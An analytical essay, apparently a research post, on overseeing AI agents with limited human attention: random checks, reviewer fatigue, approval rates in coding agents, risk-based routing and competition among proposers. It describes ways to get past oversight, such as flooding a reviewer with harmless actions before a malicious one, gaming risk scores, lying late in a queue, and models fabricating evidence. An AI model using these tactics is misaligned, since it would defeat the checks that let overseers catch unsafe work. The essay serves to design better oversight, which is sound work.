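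Dall'Ara's sender doesn't know how good the reader's alternative is or how much effort attention takes her. Under a standard assumption about the likely alternatives, the best message still reveals the exact value of weak proposals and groups the strong ones together. Any equilibrium message of this kind contains more information when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none. An overseer can therefore benefit from being visibly unwilling to read vague reports, provided the agent can't relabel its weak proposals as strong.

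Honest information can make decisions worse if it leads the overseer to stop reading. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, give an example in which a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 1 for the 30 percent of patients with a mild condition, 3 for the 10 percent with a severe one, and −3 for the other 60 percent. Without advice, the doctor examines patients before deciding, and the decisions are worth 0.364 on average. When an AI system identifies every severe case without error, the doctor treats those patients and sends the rest home unexamined. Patients with mild conditions lose more than those with severe ones gain, and the average falls to 0.300.

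The doctor is still better off after counting the effort saved, so nobody in the example has made a mistake. An agent that reliably flags its few outstanding proposals could similarly lead an overseer to reject all the others unread. Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't lower the average quality of decisions this way when there are only two possibilities. They recommend that organisations record how advice changes both follow-up checks and final decisions.

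### Evidence on how people allocate attention

In the laboratory experiments in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023), people looked at red and blue balls on a screen and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. They had no time limit, so anyone who found attention effortless could have counted the balls and never made a mistake. Most people didn't, but they attended more closely when a correct answer was worth more. In the paper's 2018 draft, 81 percent of subjects in the incentives experiment showed no significant departure from the general theory, which allows any cost of attention.

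Mutual information fitted the data less well as a cost function. Subjects responded to higher rewards more weakly than it predicts. They also found it much easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, although it predicts that the two tasks are equally hard when the payoffs are the same. The cost functions that fitted best relaxed both predictions. *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention* (Dewan and Neligh, 2019) also found that most people did better as rewards rose, but its evidence on the shape of their cost functions was mixed.

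Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss an older experiment in which people made more errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place. With a mutual-information cost, the place wouldn't affect the error rate. This suggests that an overseer will miss an agent's flaws more often if they are subtle or somewhere she doesn't expect them.

How the model measures the effort of checking matters most for rare and serious failures. In the approval example, doubling the harm from 5 to 10 reduces the share of bad proposals that she tolerates unread from 3.4 percent to 0.27 percent. If each check takes a fixed effort, as in Kuhle's model, doubling the harm only halves the share. This is because, when effort is measured by mutual information, settling a question whose answer is almost certain takes little effort. The effort of settling whether a proposal is bad is 1.39 when the odds are even but only 0.11 when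 99 percent of proposals are good. A reviewer who has to rerun an experiment to find out needs just as long in both cases. I therefore trust the three zones more than the figure of 96.6 percent, and I expect real reviewers to approve dangerous work unread more readily than the formula implies.

Maćkowiak and colleagues argue that mutual information fits best when a person often makes the same kind of decision and can ask exactly the question she wants answered. An overseer who can ask a reliable assistant about any part of a proposal is close to this situation, while one who can learn only by running the code is closer to Kuhle's.

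Outside the laboratory, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports from interviews that users of AI agents oversaw them more closely when they thought oversight was more valuable, and accepted low-stakes output more readily. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes shallow review as a rational response when the harm from a missed defect feels remote. Neither paper shows that users judged the stakes correctly. Rational inattention theory also leaves out the fatigue that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes in people who approve one prompt after another.

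### What a commitment to random checks adds

An overseer who reads only when it seems worthwhile will never read the work of an agent she trusts, unless she commits to checking some of its proposals at random. Suppose each full check reduces her payoff by 0.5. Without commitment, she trusts any agent whose proposals are good at least 90 percent of the time, so an agent can let quality slip to that level. Her average payoff per proposal is then 0.4, which is 0.9 from good proposals minus 0.5 from bad ones. If she instead checks slightly more than 20 percent of proposals at random and can impose a penalty of 4, the agent no longer gains by cutting corners. If all the bad proposals came from cutting corners, her average payoff rises to about 0.9, which is 1 minus the 0.1 lost to checking. She will be tempted to skip these checks, as with any she has promised, because almost all of them will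 confirm what she already believes.

Random checks also keep her beliefs up to date. If she randomly checks 100 of a trusted agent's 500 proposals and the share that are good has fallen from 99 to 90 percent, she can expect to find about ten bad ones instead of one. A few random checks also let an agent with a poor record show that it has improved, which it can't do while she rejects all its proposals unread.

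## How a reviewer's reliability falls as the load rises

The calculations so far give every check the same chance, *d*, of catching a false claim. This is nearly true of an automated test, whose thousandth run is as good as its first. But a person may catch a smaller share of false claims after hours of reading, or when false claims become rare. A checking rule that deters false claims makes them rare, so it may also make the reviewer less likely to catch those that remain.

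### Rare faults are easier to miss

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mostly through visual search, in which a person says whether a display contains a target, such as a T among many Ls. As *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Later experiments found this *low-prevalence effect* with baggage X-rays, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

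When targets are rare, a searcher might miss more of them because she gets worse at telling them from other things, or because she wants more evidence before she reports one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these two explanations. It found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things. But the evidence people demanded rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average when targets became rare, with no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

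To see the effect of such a shift, suppose the reviewer rates how suspicious each proposal seems on a numerical scale. Her ratings of sound proposals follow a bell curve centred on 0, and her ratings of flawed ones follow a bell curve centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If she rejects everything rated above 1.5, she misses 7 percent of the flawed proposals and wrongly rejects 7 percent of the sound ones. If she raises the threshold to 2.48, she misses 30 percent of the flawed proposals but wrongly rejects only 0.7 percent of the sound ones.

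When one proposal in a hundred is flawed, the higher cutoff is right if a miss does about five times as much harm as a false alarm. If a miss does fifty times as much harm, the cutoff should be about 1.7, and the reviewer would miss 10 percent of flawed proposals. Some of the effect may therefore be as sensible as approving a trusted agent's work unread. But she may get used to harmless cases and keep the same cutoff where a miss would be disastrous.

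The cutoff also changes how many random checks she needs. With a penalty of 4 and a shortlist of twenty, five checks deter false claims if she misses 7 percent of the false claims she checks, but she needs six if she misses 30 percent. Five are enough only if she catches at least 80 percent, which she does while false claims are common but not once they are rare. With five checks, false claims would therefore settle at a rate high enough to keep her alert. But the lower cutoff is harder on honest proposers. If she penalizes them for her own false alarms and checks just often enough to deter lying, they lose about 7 percent of the value of an approval, compared with 1 percent at the higher cutoff.

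Attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short bursts of common targets with feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success with known targets scattered through the task, each followed by feedback. But this mostly helped people find targets like the ones planted. If an overseer plants only examples of invented results in a reviewer's queue, the reviewer may therefore get no better at noticing selective reporting.

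Feedback can also make things worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. A reviewer who learns after each check that the proposal was sound gets much the same feedback. Most reviewers of agents' work get less feedback than that, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them.

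Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of displays, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter sessions should help more than reminders of how serious a miss would be.

Searching a display takes seconds, while checking a proposal can take an hour. A reviewer who reruns an experiment and compares two numbers has little room to shift her cutoff. The results apply more directly to skimming, where she has to notice something odd among many lines that look normal.

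### When each review makes the next one worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires. An automated guard gives each action that a coding agent proposes a risk score, lets the low-scoring actions go ahead and sends the rest to a person. The person's chance of stopping a dangerous action at review number ℓ is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of *C* reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, until the reviewer catches only 20 percent of dangerous actions. With *C* = 25, reliability is 50 percent at the 50th review and reaches the 20 percent floor at the 65th.

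Turan applied this formula to 125 actions, such as installing a package or deleting files, and varied the score at which the guard calls the person:

| Capacity *C* | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

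Turan tested no people, and the finding that sending everything to the reviewer is worse follows from the fatigue Turan assumed. The percentages also depend on Turan's unusual set of 125 actions, which were chosen as hard cases. Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning they needed a person's approval or should never run. A normal working day would contain far more harmless actions, which would use up the reviewer's capacity for little benefit.

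The formula also implies that each review makes only later reviews less reliable. Sending more actions can therefore do damage only if some of them are reviewed before dangerous ones. Suppose the reviewer with *C* = 25 sees all 125 actions, and a perfect score puts the 83 dangerous ones first. About 37 percent of the dangerous actions then get through, which is better than the 42 percent in Turan's best case. Reviewing the harmless actions afterwards only takes time. No real score is perfect, but an overseer who can collect proposals and read the riskiest first has less reason to leave any out. This doesn't work for an agent that needs permission to run its next command, unless it can work on something else while it waits.

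The order of review also affects deterrence. Suppose a reviewer with *C* = 25 reads all 100 code changes that arrive in a week, and the penalty for a false claim is twice the value of approval. She then has to catch at least a third of false claims to deter them. If she reads the changes in random order, she has a 56 percent chance of catching each false claim, which is more than enough. If she reads them in order of arrival, her reliability falls below a third from the 59th change on, and an agent that knows it is late in the queue gains by lying.

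An attacker could exploit the same weakness by submitting many harmless actions before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation of this attack, if the guard sends 88 percent of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeds 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the guard sends only 26 percent, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer begins to tire, which delays the attack but doesn't prevent it.

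### How closely people supervise agents

Field data suggest that the model overestimates the reliability of fresh reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to work with the agent, and partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6 percent of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

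Even the early figure is below the floor in Turan's formula, so most of the problem existed from the start and a rest would not have solved it. The later decline may come from fatigue or from the low-prevalence effect, since a person who has seen 50 harmless requests also comes to expect another harmless one. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have had less reason to care. Still, if *d* is 13.6 percent, reviewing every request deters a false claim only when the penalty is more than six times the value of approval.

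People review some decisions more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but 3 percent of its individual requests. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. They seem to have shifted some of their attention to when it was most useful.

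Developers' accounts of their own habits fit this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. These answers are self-reported, and the testers' results suggest that many people who believe they read carefully would still miss a dangerous command.

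*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes the shortcuts developers take when reviewing an agent's work. It draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they often took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed for anything odd. Some relied on the agent most for work they knew least about, such as code in an unfamiliar programming language. These developers mostly delegated small tasks, for which a quick check may be enough.

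In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch, although the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

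In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied tests, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, and in five of those they misread it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the cases in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. A count of completed reviews would therefore be a poor measure of *d*, because most reviews that missed the defect also included extra checks.

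The success rate rose from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had done. Fatigue would have lowered the rate, though six tasks may be too few to tire anyone. A visible failure also seemed to make people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the 1-in-11 figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

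Fewer requests don't necessarily bring more careful decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

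| Who decides | Participants | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model approves some actions and refers the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| The person sets standing rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, so they made up 70 percent of requests instead of 39 percent. People should have blocked more of them if rarity and volume had been the main obstacles, but they didn't. But the task was partly a matter of taste. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad it did.

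Standing rules did worst because people seldom used them to decide anything in advance. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

A better display may not help much either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Rest also would not restore a skill that reviewers have lost. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that long use of agents wears down the expertise that oversight requires, and recommends rotating reviewers and keeping them in practice at the work itself.

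### Sending people the riskiest cases

An overseer whose attention declines needs a way to decide which cases to spend it on. Computer scientists study this as *learning to defer*, in which a system learns when to decide a case itself and when to pass it to a person. Early work mostly assumed that the person's reliability is fixed. Turan points to two later systems. FALCON models a person who tires, while DeCCaF limits how many cases each person can take and accounts for some mistakes being more harmful than others.

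Turan's formula can be used to work out whether an extra review is worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 is about to do her 40th review, where she would have a 70 percent chance of catching a dangerous action. Three of the 20 actions she reviews afterward will be dangerous. Doing the extra review now lowers her chance of catching each of those three by 0.02, so she will miss 0.06 more dangerous actions on average. If all dangerous actions do equal harm, the extra review is worthwhile only if the action has at least a 0.06/0.7, or 9 percent, chance of being dangerous. If ten dangerous actions were still to come, the threshold would be 29 percent.

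Routing can also make flawed cases more common among those a person sees. If two of 100 code changes are flawed and both score among the riskiest 20, a reviewer who sees only those 20 gets one flawed change in ten instead of one in 50. But if a flawed change gets a low score, it may go unreviewed, or a reviewer who knows the score may check it less carefully.

How much a reviewer adds also depends on whether they catch what the automated check misses. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers caught six of the 116 it let through. Having a person review every command as well would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. For these commands at least, the person's time would have been better used elsewhere.

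The best evidence for routing by risk comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening ...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one arm, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest. The AI arm detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent in the usual arm, and had no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44 percent lower reading workload with AI, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news service ecancer.

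Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The AI system also marked suspicious areas on the images, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from routing alone. And a radiologist still read every mammogram, whereas an overseer with ten checks for 100 proposals has to leave most unread.

More importantly, a tumour can't change its appearance because mammograms with low scores get only one reading, but an AI agent that learns which proposals get a light reading may come to write its proposals that way, whether or not they are sound. The score would then become less accurate where the overseer relies on it most. Tests against a fixed set of attacks don't show how quickly this would happen. In Anthropic's tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of synthetic attacks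 that the automated check missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the check, but Apollo didn't design new attacks against the strengthened version.

The random checks that deter false claims also guard against agents that write proposals to get a low score, as long as the overseer ignores the score when she chooses which proposals to check. If these checks start to find more flaws among low-scoring proposals, either the work has changed or the agents have learned how to get low scores.

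## Whether adding proposers helps or dilutes oversight

A longer queue can tire a reviewer, but it also gives her more proposals to choose from. The net effect depends mostly on whether the number of approvals grows with the number of proposals.

### A fixed number of approvals

Take the overseer who has one approval to give, pays 0.08 per check, and receives proposals that are each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Under the favored-agent mechanism, she approves one favored proposal unchecked unless another proposer claims more than 0.4, in which case she checks the highest claim. Her average payoff rises with the number of proposers, although she never makes more than one check:

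| Proposers | Chance that she makes a check | Average payoff | Average payoff if she always checks the highest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.608 | 0.587 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.754 | 0.753 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.910 | 0.910 |

The best of *n* such proposals is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so her payoff cannot exceed 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. Each additional proposer adds less than the one before, and the eleventh adds about 0.008.

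The last column shows that favoring a proposer is hardly worthwhile once there are five. An overseer with many proposers can check the highest claim every time, so no proposer can become the favorite by making its work hard to check.

More proposals also help an overseer with 20 approvals and 10 checks, provided she can impose a penalty of 4. She draws her checks from a shortlist of 20, so a false claim on the list has a 50 percent chance of being checked whether she receives 100 proposals or 10,000. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all claims are honest, her 20 approvals are worth a total of 17.9 with 100 proposals and 19.8 with 1,000.

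Without a penalty, she gains less from a longer list. She can check and approve the ten highest claims and assign the other ten approvals by lottery, which keeps everyone honest. Her total then rises only from 14.0 to 14.9, because the lottery does not benefit from the longer list. If she can't keep claims honest, a longer list doesn't help her. When 30 percent of proposals are sound and everyone claims a 10, about eight of her twenty approvals are sound, however many proposals she receives.

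### Approvals that grow with the queue

Now suppose she approves 20 percent of the proposals, still with ten checks and a deterrence threshold of 0.2. With *n* proposals, the shortlist has 0.2*n* places, and each shortlisted proposal has a 10/(0.2*n*) = 50/*n* chance of being checked. That chance is at least 0.2 only if *n* is at most 250.

Beyond that point, oversight fails abruptly. At 250 proposals, she approves 50, all of them sound. At 260, she approves 52, and each has a 19.2 percent chance of being checked. Every proposer with an unsound proposal now gains by lying, so all 260 claim a 10, and only about 18 of the 52 she approves are sound. Real proposers probably differ in what they stand to gain and lose, which would make the decline more gradual.

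The overseer's checks limit how many proposals she can approve while still deterring false claims. Ten perfect checks protect at most 10/0.2 = 50 approvals, even if she receives 1,000 proposals. To approve more, she needs one extra check for every five extra approvals, or a larger penalty. If a longer queue tires her so much that she catches only 80 percent of the false claims she checks, ten checks protect only 40 approvals.

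A software team that accepts every sound change can't cap its approvals this way, so it has to add checks as it adds agents. A team choosing one of several designs can add agents much more safely.

### The work of reading claims

So far we have assumed that the overseer can rank the claims without effort. This is reasonable if each claim is a number that software can sort, but not if each comes in a ten-page report.

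Suppose that reading a claim lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.005, a sixteenth as much as a check does. If she can approve only one proposal, reading all 100 claims takes 0.5 off her payoff and leaves an average of 0.41, which is less than the 0.5 she would get by approving any proposal unread. If she has to fix the number of claims in advance, she should read 13, for an average payoff of 0.78. She does better with Weitzman's rule for opening boxes, reading claims in random order until she finds one above 0.9 and then checking it. On average, she reads ten claims and gets 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.82.

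In this calculation, the extra proposals are as good on average as the original ones. Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, studies the case where they are worse. Several experts each want a decision-maker to take a different action, and each can send her short cues about how promising that action is. As sending cues becomes easier, more experts enter, and at first she benefits from the wider choice. But the newcomers' actions are less promising, so she has to read more cues to find a good one. Eventually, reading cues is no longer worthwhile and she picks at random.

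A simplified version shows how this could happen with AI agents. Suppose thirty proposals are promising and the rest are worthless. Approving a promising one is worth 1, and reading a summary shows whether a proposal is promising but reduces the overseer's payoff by 0.05. With 100 proposals, she reads about three summaries to find a promising one and nets 0.84. With 500, she reads about 16 and nets 0.19. With more than 587, she does better to stop reading and pick at random, which gives her an average payoff of only about 0.05, even though the thirty promising proposals are still in the queue.

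No single newcomer has a reason to stay out, because each ignores the extra reading it causes. Persson therefore concludes that a person with limited attention may want to restrict who can approach her, even though this narrows her choice. An overseer of AI agents could allow each agent a fixed number of submissions or deduct something from its budget for each one. I think some such limit is usually needed, because AI agents can write proposals so easily.

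Persson also shows that a single expert can overload a reader. If he must disclose an unfavorable fact, he can surround it with irrelevant ones. If he must also explain everything simply, he can make the product itself more complicated. The overseer should therefore limit the length of each proposal as well as the number of proposals.

### Whether rivals reveal more

Competition may also change what proposers reveal. In *Competitive Information Disclosure by Multiple Senders*, Au and Kawai (2020) study proposers who compete for one approval. Each proposer chooses how informative a test to run on its own proposal, and the overseer sees the result. Au and Kawai prove that each proposer discloses more as the number of rivals grows, approaching full disclosure as that number goes to infinity.

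*Competition in Information Disclosure* works out the case in which each proposal is simply good or bad. If 30 percent of proposals are sound and the overseer has to approve one, the equilibrium looks like this:

| Proposers | Share of sound proposals that the tests prove sound | Chance that the approved proposal is sound | Same chance with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
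| 2 | 0 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 0 | 54% | 66% |
| 5 | 68% | 79% | 83% |
| 10 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

A lone proposer wins whatever it reveals, so it reveals nothing. If two proposers both revealed nothing, the overseer would be 30 percent sure that each proposal was sound. Either proposer could then win almost every time by running a test that usually raised her estimate to 31 percent and occasionally lowered it to zero. In equilibrium, each runs a test that can leave her estimate anywhere between 0 and 60 percent. With ten proposers, a proposal is likely to win only if she is nearly certain it is sound, so proposers provide proof for nearly every sound proposal.

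These proposers are equally good on average. When their averages differ, there may be no equilibrium, as Du, Tang and colleagues (2024) show in *Competitive Information Design with Asymmetric Senders*. When proposals are related, a good result for one proposer suggests that its rival will get a good result too, which can weaken the incentive to disclose. Au and Kawai call this a "good-news curse" in *Competitive Disclosure of Correlated Information*. But if one proposal is better on average and the two are very closely related, competition becomes so intense that both proposers disclose everything.

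Sometimes several agents report on the same question, such as whether a database migration is safe. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, point out that each agent can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. If any agent would prefer the overseer to know more, it can tell her, so competition tends to increase what she learns. This requires that every agent can investigate whatever it likes. In a later version, Gentzkow and Kamenica allow for agents with a more limited choice of what to reveal, and find that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general.

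An overseer may even learn more by listening to fewer agents. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a policy is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and two experts know which. Each expert has a small chance, say 10 percent, of wanting what the policymaker wants, and otherwise wants the policy adopted regardless. With only one expert available, the policymaker decides correctly 55 percent of the time. If she listens to both, there is an equilibrium in which she is right about 60 percent of the time. But if both experts commit in advance to how they will report, and she then chooses one to consult, she is right every time.

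The reason is that each expert wants to be the one she consults, since he can then shape the advice to suit himself whenever their interests agree. He can win her over by promising slightly more informative reports than his rival, and his rival can do the same, until both promise the whole truth. The argument fails if the experts always want the same thing, because then neither cares which of them she consults. It would fail, for example, with two copies of a model that both try to get every proposal approved.

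Limited attention can produce a similar threat without a rule about whom to consult. *Competitive Disclosure of Information to a Rationally Inattentive Consumer* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2021) models two firms that decide how much to disclose about their products and a buyer who decides how much of that information to take in. In an earlier version, *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2020), attention lowers her payoff by *k* times the average squared change in her belief about a product.

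Suppose two proposals are each equally likely to be good or bad, and *k* is 1.25. If both proposers disclose everything, it is optimal for the overseer to read one proposal until she is either 70 or 30 percent sure that it is good. At 70 percent she approves it, and at 30 percent she approves the other one unread. Her choice is good 60 percent of the time, and reading lowers her payoff by 0.05. If the proposer she meant to check hides the details, she can read the other proposal instead and do just as well. Hiding the details doesn't improve a proposer's chance of approval, so it is an equilibrium for both to disclose everything she wants to know.

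This works only when reading takes enough effort that one proposal gives her all the information she wants. If it takes less effort, she wants to learn about both, and full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium. Jain and Whitmeyer find that she can sometimes make better choices on average than she would if reading took no effort.

In *Dynamic Competition for Attention* (Knoepfle, 2024), the senders want attention itself and don't care what the reader decides. A single sender eventually reveals everything, but so slowly that the reader's effort uses up the entire benefit. Suppose two AI advisers each have a report, either report alone is worth 0.8 to the overseer, and both together are worth 1. Each adviser can take only 0.2 worth of her attention, because that is what its report adds once she has the other. She gives up 0.4 in attention and keeps 0.6. With very many similarly informed senders,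 the reader learns the truth at once.

Knoepfle's result holds only if each adviser's information is worth more when the others have revealed less. This condition fails if one adviser has an encrypted file and the other has the password. Neither can offer the overseer anything useful alone, so she might learn nothing from either.

Competition has the opposite effect in *Can Media Pluralism Be Harmful to News Quality?* (Innocenti, 2021). Two news sources want opposite decisions, readers start with different beliefs, and each reader has time for only one source. A source reveals just enough to persuade the readers it wants to convert, which leaves them no better off than if they had ignored it, so they turn to the source that already agrees with them. Once a source has only readers who agree with it, it has no reason to tell them anything informative. When there are two groups of readers and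 each group stays together, this is the only equilibrium, and both groups get worse information than a single source would have given.

Innocenti's result depends on having several readers who disagree and on each source giving all of them the same message. In Jain and Whitmeyer's model, by contrast, the buyer can turn to a firm's rival if the firm hides details. If a company lets reviewers choose which agents to follow, it could resemble Innocenti's model, with each agent's admirers reading only that agent's reports. The company could avoid this by assigning reviewers to agents. Innocenti finds that a platform can similarly restore informative news by directing readers' attention.

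All these models assume that a proposer can withhold or blur information but can't invent it. Language models can, and competition may reward them for it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over customers, voters and social media users, and found misaligned behavior even when they instructed the models to stay truthful. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training models only to shift a listener's beliefs more than quadrupled their fabrications. The study's best remedy combined guidance on honest persuasion with deductions for misconduct during training. An overseer can therefore expect competition to bring out more information only if her checks and penalties already deter invented evidence.

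### Choosing among agents with different aims

Agents that never lie can still leave out the solutions the overseer would like best. Economists call this problem *delegated choice*. An agent finds several solutions and proposes one. The overseer sees only the proposed solution and what it is worth to her, then accepts or rejects it. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (2026) recounts a result by Kleinberg and Kleinberg that, with one agent, a suitable acceptance rule guarantees her at least half of what she would get by choosing for herself.

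Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023), in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, find that competition between agents can get the overseer a much better solution. Suppose agent A's best solution is worth 9 to the overseer and agent B's best is worth 7. Without competition, A might propose a solution worth only 2 to the overseer because it suits A better. But if A knows what B could offer and the overseer takes the best proposal, A has to propose something worth at least 7 to win. In general, the overseer gets a solution worth at least as much as the second-best agent's best.

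Suppose each agent has five solutions, and each solution's value to the overseer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a lone agent's preferences are unrelated to hers, she gets 0.5 on average by accepting whatever it proposes. She can raise this to about 0.74 by rejecting anything below 0.59, but she has to know how the values are distributed to find that cutoff. With two agents, she is guaranteed an average of 0.76 without knowing the distribution or setting a cutoff. The guarantee rises to 0.92 with five agents and 0.96 with ten.

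The guarantee is weak if one agent is far more capable than the others, because the second-best agent then has little to offer. It can also fail when agents don't know what their rivals have found. If the solutions an agent likes best are the ones the overseer likes least, a proposal that is better for the overseer is more likely to win but worth less to the agent. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct a case in which every agent prefers a small chance of getting what it wants to a larger chance of getting something it likes less, so each proposes whichever of its solutions is worst for the overseer.

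The overseer also has to see what every proposal is worth. If she can examine only ten proposals from 100 agents and sets no cutoff, the paper's guarantee falls from the best solution of the second-best agent to that of the 92nd-best, since the ten she examines might be from the ten weakest agents. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) defends the usual assumption of easy verification by noting that implementing a proposal can reveal a false report. That helps when she can easily undo the proposal. Otherwise, she has to rely on the agents' claims to choose which proposals to examine, and she again needs a checking rule that keeps those claims honest.

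In Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, several AI systems advise a user who makes the decision herself. None of them wants exactly what she wants, but some weighted combination of their aims comes close. If *U*ᵢ is what system *i* gets from an outcome and *u* is what the user gets, the condition is

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* ≈ *u*,

where no weight is negative and *c* is a constant. In the paper's example, each system wants patients to recover but also wants doctors to prescribe one company's drugs. If every relevant company has a system, the average system cares only about recovery, because one company's extra sale is another's loss.

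Suppose the doctor tests all the systems and uses only the one that helps her most. If they all gave biased advice, any of them could get her to choose it by offering the advice a perfectly aligned system would give. Better advice raises the weighted total of the systems' payoffs, so at least one system gains by offering it. Biased advice therefore can't last in equilibrium. If the weighted total differs from her aims by at most *ε*, she loses at most 2*ε* compared with using an aligned system.

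Agents that submit proposals must care about more than winning for this argument to apply to them. Suppose 100 agents advise an overseer on which 20 of their proposals to approve. Each gets 1 if she approves its proposal, plus a small amount *α* times the total quality of the approved proposals. Their payoffs sum to 20 plus 100*α* times the total quality. The 20 is the same whichever proposals she approves, so only quality changes the sum. If *α* is zero, the sum never changes and so doesn't reflect her aims. If *α* is tiny, the weights have to be large, and they magnify any error in the assumption.

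If the overseer can approve every proposal, the agents' desire to win no longer cancels out. The second term becomes the number of approvals, so every agent favors more approvals, and no choice of weights removes that bias. Competition therefore corrects the agents' aims only when approvals are scarce.

Collina and colleagues tested the condition with up to 100 versions of one model, GPT-4.1 mini, each with a differently worded prompt. The best weighted combination matched a target set of ethical judgments with about 52 percent less error than the best single version, and people's film ratings with 71 to 75 percent less. A simple average did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best single version. The researchers also simulated competition among up to six systems. In most cases, the user gained a lot when a second system joined the first.

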